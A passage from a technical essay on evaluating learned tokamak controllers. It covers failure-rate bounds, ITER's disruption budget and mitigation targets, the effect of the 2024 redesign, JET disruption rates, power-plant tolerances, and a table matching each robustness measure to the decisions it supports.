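| Middle | 1% | 1 | 63% | 8% |
| High | 2% | 2 | 87% | 32% |

If a failure only takes time to repair, the expected number of failures is enough for planning. If the first failure destroys the machine, the operators need to know the probability of at least one, which is 10% at the low level. If they have spare parts for two repairs, they need to know the probability of three or more. Planning for the expected number alone is risky, because at the middle level A fails more than once in 26% of campaigns.

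In practice, the operators don't know p and have only a bound from a test. If n test runs had no failures, the 95% upper bound on the chance of at least one failure in the next N runs is 1 − 0.05^(N/n). After 300 failure-free test runs, the bound for a campaign of 100 runs is 63%. This is an upper limit, and if every failure rate seemed equally plausible before the test, the estimated chance of a failure in the campaign would be 25%. Getting the bound down to 5% takes about 58 failure-free test runs for each run in the campaign, or about 5,800 for a campaign of 100.

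### ITER's disruption budget

Because disruptions differ so much in severity, ITER's planners weight each one by the loads it puts on the machine. *Plasma disruption management in ITER* (Lehnen, 2016) describes a running account, called the disruption budget, from which each disruption uses up an amount that depends on those loads.

The first load comes from the *thermal quench*, when the plasma releases its heat onto the wall within milliseconds. The plasma current then dies away in the *current quench*. This produces strong electromagnetic forces, and currents flowing partly through the wall heat it further. The current quench can also accelerate some electrons to nearly the speed of light. These *runaway electrons* can strike a small area of the wall and penetrate deep into the metal.

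Lehnen bases the budget on how many events of each kind the machine can withstand. Metal fatigue, forces on the structure and erosion of the wall limit that number. A protective system can *mitigate* a disruption by injecting material that makes the plasma radiate its energy more evenly. A mitigated disruption still uses some of the budget, because the flash of radiation erodes the wall.

A simple version of such an account is

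budget used = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + …

where nᵢ is the number of events of type i so far and Nᵢ is the number the machine could withstand if nothing else happened. In an invented example, a machine can withstand 1,000 mitigated disruptions or two unmitigated ones. In 10,000 discharges, it has 99 mitigated disruptions and one unmitigated one. It has then used 99/1,000 + 1/2, or about 60%, of its budget. The single unmitigated disruption accounts for five-sixths of that, which a count of 100 disruptions would not show.

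This sum assumes that one event does not make the next one worse. Pitts, Loarte and colleagues (2025) describe how that assumption could fail in *Plasma-wall interaction impact of the ITER re-baseline*. Molten metal might bridge the roughly millimetre-wide gaps between wall segments and connect them electrically. Later disruptions, even mitigated ones, could then drive large currents through the connected segments and break a panel. In experiments on two smaller tokamaks, the molten tungsten solidified before it could fill such gaps, so this may not happen on ITER.

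### Why the current matters

A plasma's magnetic energy grows with the square of its current, so a plasma at ITER's full current of 15 megaamperes has four times as much as one at 7.5. Pitts and colleagues simulated the worst unmitigated current quenches and found that tungsten panels at the top of the machine start to melt at about 11 to 12 megaamperes. Beryllium, the wall material in the earlier design, already melts substantially at 7.5 megaamperes. At full current, the tungsten loses up to 0.4 millimetres of depth, about a seventh as much as beryllium.

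However, damage does not necessarily rise smoothly with current. In a second simulation, which included the cloud of metal vapour that forms in front of the wall, the tungsten melted about as deeply at 10 megaamperes as at 15. At 15 megaamperes the cloud radiates away about half of the magnetic energy, but at 10 there is too little vapour to help much.

Runaway electrons are a worse danger because a single event can cause a water leak. They could carry up to 10 megaamperes on ITER. Loarte, Pitts and colleagues estimate that the final wall could just survive 9 megaamperes if the electrons hit many panels within about a millisecond, but only 2 to 4 megaamperes if they hit over a tenth of a second, even with the load spread evenly around the machine (*Change of Wall Material from Beryllium to Tungsten in the New ITER Baseline*, 2025). The designers therefore made the tungsten 12 millimetres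 thick where runaway electrons are most likely to hit, compared with 6 elsewhere. Even so, Ratynskaia, Paschalidis and colleagues expect the final wall to withstand only a very small number of the worst events before workers have to replace damaged parts (*Thermal resilience of the ITER tungsten first wall to runaway electron impact*, 2025).

A failure rate gives a disruption at 15 megaamperes the same weight as one at 3 megaamperes. *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV* gives 3 megaamperes as the level at which a full-current ITER plasma can end harmlessly. A controller that fails twice as often, but only after it has brought the current down, could therefore use up far less of the equipment's tolerance for failures.

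### What a protective system changes

*Progress in Disruption Prevention for ITER* (Strait, Barr and colleagues, 2019) gives the most useful planning figures for judging a controller. At currents above 8.4 megaamperes, ITER may be able to tolerate only one or two unmitigated disruptions in its lifetime. The tolerable rate of unmitigated disruptions therefore drops to about 1 in 10,000 discharges as the current approaches 15 megaamperes. At full fusion power, ITER can tolerate disruptions in about 1% of discharges if the protective system mitigates 95 to 99% of those disruptions.

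The 95 and 99% are targets for different loads, according to Lehnen, and not the ends of a range of uncertainty. The system should mitigate 95% of thermal quenches and 99% of current quenches. The current-quench target can be higher because the current quench comes second, so the system can still react to a disruption that it failed to predict. Multiplying by the disruption rate gives

unmitigated thermal quenches: 1% × 5% = 5 in 10,000 discharges

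unmitigated current quenches: 1% × 1% = 1 in 10,000 discharges

The protective system thus allows the controller to fail 20 to 100 times as often as the machine could otherwise tolerate. It also makes the controller much easier to test. Loarte and colleagues expect ITER to run 13 good pulses a day for 12 days, followed by two days of maintenance. At that pace, the 299 failure-free discharges needed for a 1% bound on the failure rate would take about four weeks, while the roughly 30,000 needed for a 0.01% bound would take more than seven years.

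A 1% disruption rate is still noticeable in daily operation. In a two-week cycle of 156 pulses, ITER would have 1.6 disruptions on average and a 79% chance of at least one.

Engineers also have to show that the protective system works, and demonstrating a 99% success rate likewise takes 299 successful mitigations in a row. If they could test the system only on the 1% of discharges that disrupt on their own, they would again need about 30,000 discharges. Splitting the requirement therefore saves time only if engineers can trigger disruptions deliberately or test the system in some other way.

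The multiplication also assumes that the protective system works equally well on whatever disruptions the new controller causes. A faulty magnetic sensor, for example, could give the controller wrong readings and also delay the protective system. Suppose such faults cause one disruption in ten, and the system misses half of these but only 1% of the rest. It then misses 5.9% overall, and the rate of unmitigated disruptions is about 6 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. At least some tests should therefore include both the learned controller and its protective system.

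It is also uncertain whether ITER can reach the mitigation targets. Its main method is to shoot shattered frozen pellets into the plasma. Pitts and colleagues note that the injection that best reduces one load can increase another, especially the load from runaway electrons. *Runaway electron generation in disruptions mitigated by deuterium and noble gas injection* (2025) reports that none of the earlier simulations it reviews found injection settings that mitigate disruptions in ITER's deuterium–tritium plasmas, the kind that will produce fusion power. If mitigation works less well than planned, the controller has to allow fewer disruptions. For example, if 90% of current quenches were mitigated, the disruption rate would have to drop to 0.1% to keep unmitigated quenches at 1 in 10,000.

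### The 2024 redesign

These planning figures predate a major redesign of ITER, adopted in 2024, which replaces the beryllium wall with tungsten and installs the wall in two stages. The first wall is temporary and has no water cooling, so melting it cannot cause a leak. *The 2024 New Baseline ITER Research Plan*, by Yoon, Deshpande and colleagues, describes how operators will use this stage to measure the loads from unmitigated disruptions and to practise mitigation. They may raise the current to the full 15 megaamperes if the electromagnetic forces allow it. The forces remain a concern because the vacuum vessel is permanent. Once the water-cooled wall is in place, the number of unmitigated disruptions "must be kept very low".

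The redesign therefore makes early disruptions less dangerous and lets engineers test the protective system on real ones, but it does not settle how many disruptions ITER can tolerate later. *Required R&D in existing fusion facilities to support the new baseline ITER Research Plan* (Loarte, de Vries and colleagues, May 2025) still listed measurements of heat, forces and runaway electrons that other tokamaks need to make before ITER can determine its operational disruption budget. The 1% and the 1 in 10,000 are best read as planning figures for the earlier design, not as confirmed limits for the new one.

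### Disruption rates on JET

*Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (2026) cites a survey by De Vries and colleagues in which roughly 3 to 4% of JET's routine shots disrupted. In one scenario of JET's record-setting campaign, the rate reached about 50% after operators raised the current. The rate planned for ITER at full power is about 1%.

Lehnen's plan requires ITER's disruption rate to fall as the current rises, whereas JET's rose steeply. The comparison is a little unfair because JET was an experimental machine whose operators deliberately pushed plasmas towards their limits. But the trend still means that a failure rate measured at half current is weak evidence about full current, however many shots engineers run. They need to treat current as a perturbation parameter and test the controller again after each increase.

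### Power plants

A power plant is meant to run for months at a time, so its operators need a failure rate per day or year instead of per shot. In *The impact of disruptions on the economics of a tokamak power plant*, Maris, Wang and colleagues (2022) model how the cost of electricity depends on factors including how often disruptions occur and how long the plant takes to recover. They use the model to set separate upper limits on the disruption rate for two designs, one similar to Europe's planned DEMO reactor and one similar to ARC, a more compact American design.

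How often a plant can tolerate disruptions depends on how long it takes to recover from each one. If a plant disrupts after every 24 hours of operation and restarts in 20 seconds, it loses about 0.02% of its time. If each recovery takes a day, it loses half.

ARC's designers aim for a plant that can withstand one mitigated disruption a day and restart within tens of seconds without interrupting its power output (Sweeney, Riccardo and colleagues, 2026, *ARC disruption physics and strategy*). By comparison, ITER would have one disruption about every eight days of operation if it ran 13 pulses a day with a 1% disruption rate.

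Eidietis (2021), in a workshop talk on disruptions, set a stricter standard for commercial reactors, under which even a gentle unplanned shutdown is unacceptable unless the reactor stores enough heat to keep generating through a restart. ARC should be able to restart without interrupting its output, which would meet that condition, so the two positions differ less than they appear to.

Tolerating a disruption a day makes the controller's task easier but requires a much more reliable protective system. If that system mitigated 99% of disruptions, a plant with one a day would have between three and four unmitigated disruptions a year. Limiting these to one in 27 years would require the system to miss no more than 1 in 10,000. Sweeney and colleagues require unmitigated disruptions to be rare but don't specify how rare. They expect to learn this from SPARC, a tokamak now under construction, where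 they predict loads within a factor of two of ARC's.

A protective system can also shut down plasmas that would not have disrupted. *A cost-based criterion for implementing data-driven disruption prediction* (2023) compares the cost of these unnecessary shutdowns with the cost of disruptions. Under assumptions the paper describes as realistic, existing prediction methods are already good enough to reduce operating costs. An operator comparing two controllers should also count false alarms, because a controller that keeps coming close to a limit may trigger many shutdowns without ever causing a disruption.

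### Which measure supports which decision

The measures in the table apply to different questions about running a controller on real equipment, and each requires an assumption that the test itself usually cannot confirm.

| Measure | Question it answers | Assumption it needs | Decision it cannot support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | Which controller earns more over many runs? | The reward includes the full cost of failures | Running a machine that one failure could destroy |
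| Worst-case mean | Which tested condition lowers average performance most? | The tested range matches real conditions | Setting a limit on failures in that condition |
| Worst episode | How badly has a run gone so far? | The simulator reproduces such runs correctly | Choosing between controllers with tests of different lengths |
| CVaR at a stated α | How bad are the worst runs on average? | The tail contains enough episodes, and reward reflects damage | Accepting a controller when even failures much rarer than α matter |
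| Failure rate with upper bound | How many failures could a campaign bring? | Runs are independent and conditions stay the same | Deciding whether the machine can afford those failures |
| Mean cost | How much gradual wear will build up? | Damage is proportional to cost | Ruling out a single destructive violation |
| Peak violation | Has any run exceeded what a part can withstand? | Sensors record the true peak | Scheduling maintenance for gradual wear |
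| Share of budget used | How much longer can the machine run? | Engineers know the damage from each kind of event | Approving a controller that fails in a new way |

For expensive equipment, it makes sense to work backwards from the last row. The operators first decide how much damage they can accept over a campaign, then divide it among the expected kinds of failure. This gives a maximum failure rate for the controller and a minimum success rate for the protective system. They can then use mean return to choose among the controllers that meet the limit. For a small robot that takes half a minute to reset, the operators can skip most of this and start with mean return.

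### What a robustness plot should report

A plot that is meant to help with such decisions should give the following at each value of the perturbation parameter:

- the number of episodes and failures for each policy, with the definition of a failure
- the failure rate with its upper bound, the confidence level and any correction for testing several settings
- CVaR or another tail measure, with α and the number of episodes in the tail
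- constraint violations, with their size and duration as well as their number
- the mean return, with a note on what the shaded band shows

Most of this fits in a small table under the curve. In an invented example, engineers test controller A for 300 episodes per level in a simulator of a machine like ITER. The upper bounds have 95% confidence after a Bonferroni correction, and the tail at each level contains 15 episodes.

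| Perturbation | Failures in 300 | Upper bound | Disruptions above 8.4 MA | CVaR, α = 5% | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 1.4% | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Middle | 3 | 3.1% | 1 | 800 | 990 |
| High | 6 | 4.5% | 4 | 600 | 980 |

The mean drops by 2% from the low level to the high one, but the number of severe disruptions rises from none to four. If the operators require a bound of 1%, controller A does not pass at any level. Controller B would not pass either, because its bound would be 1.4% at each level even with no failures.
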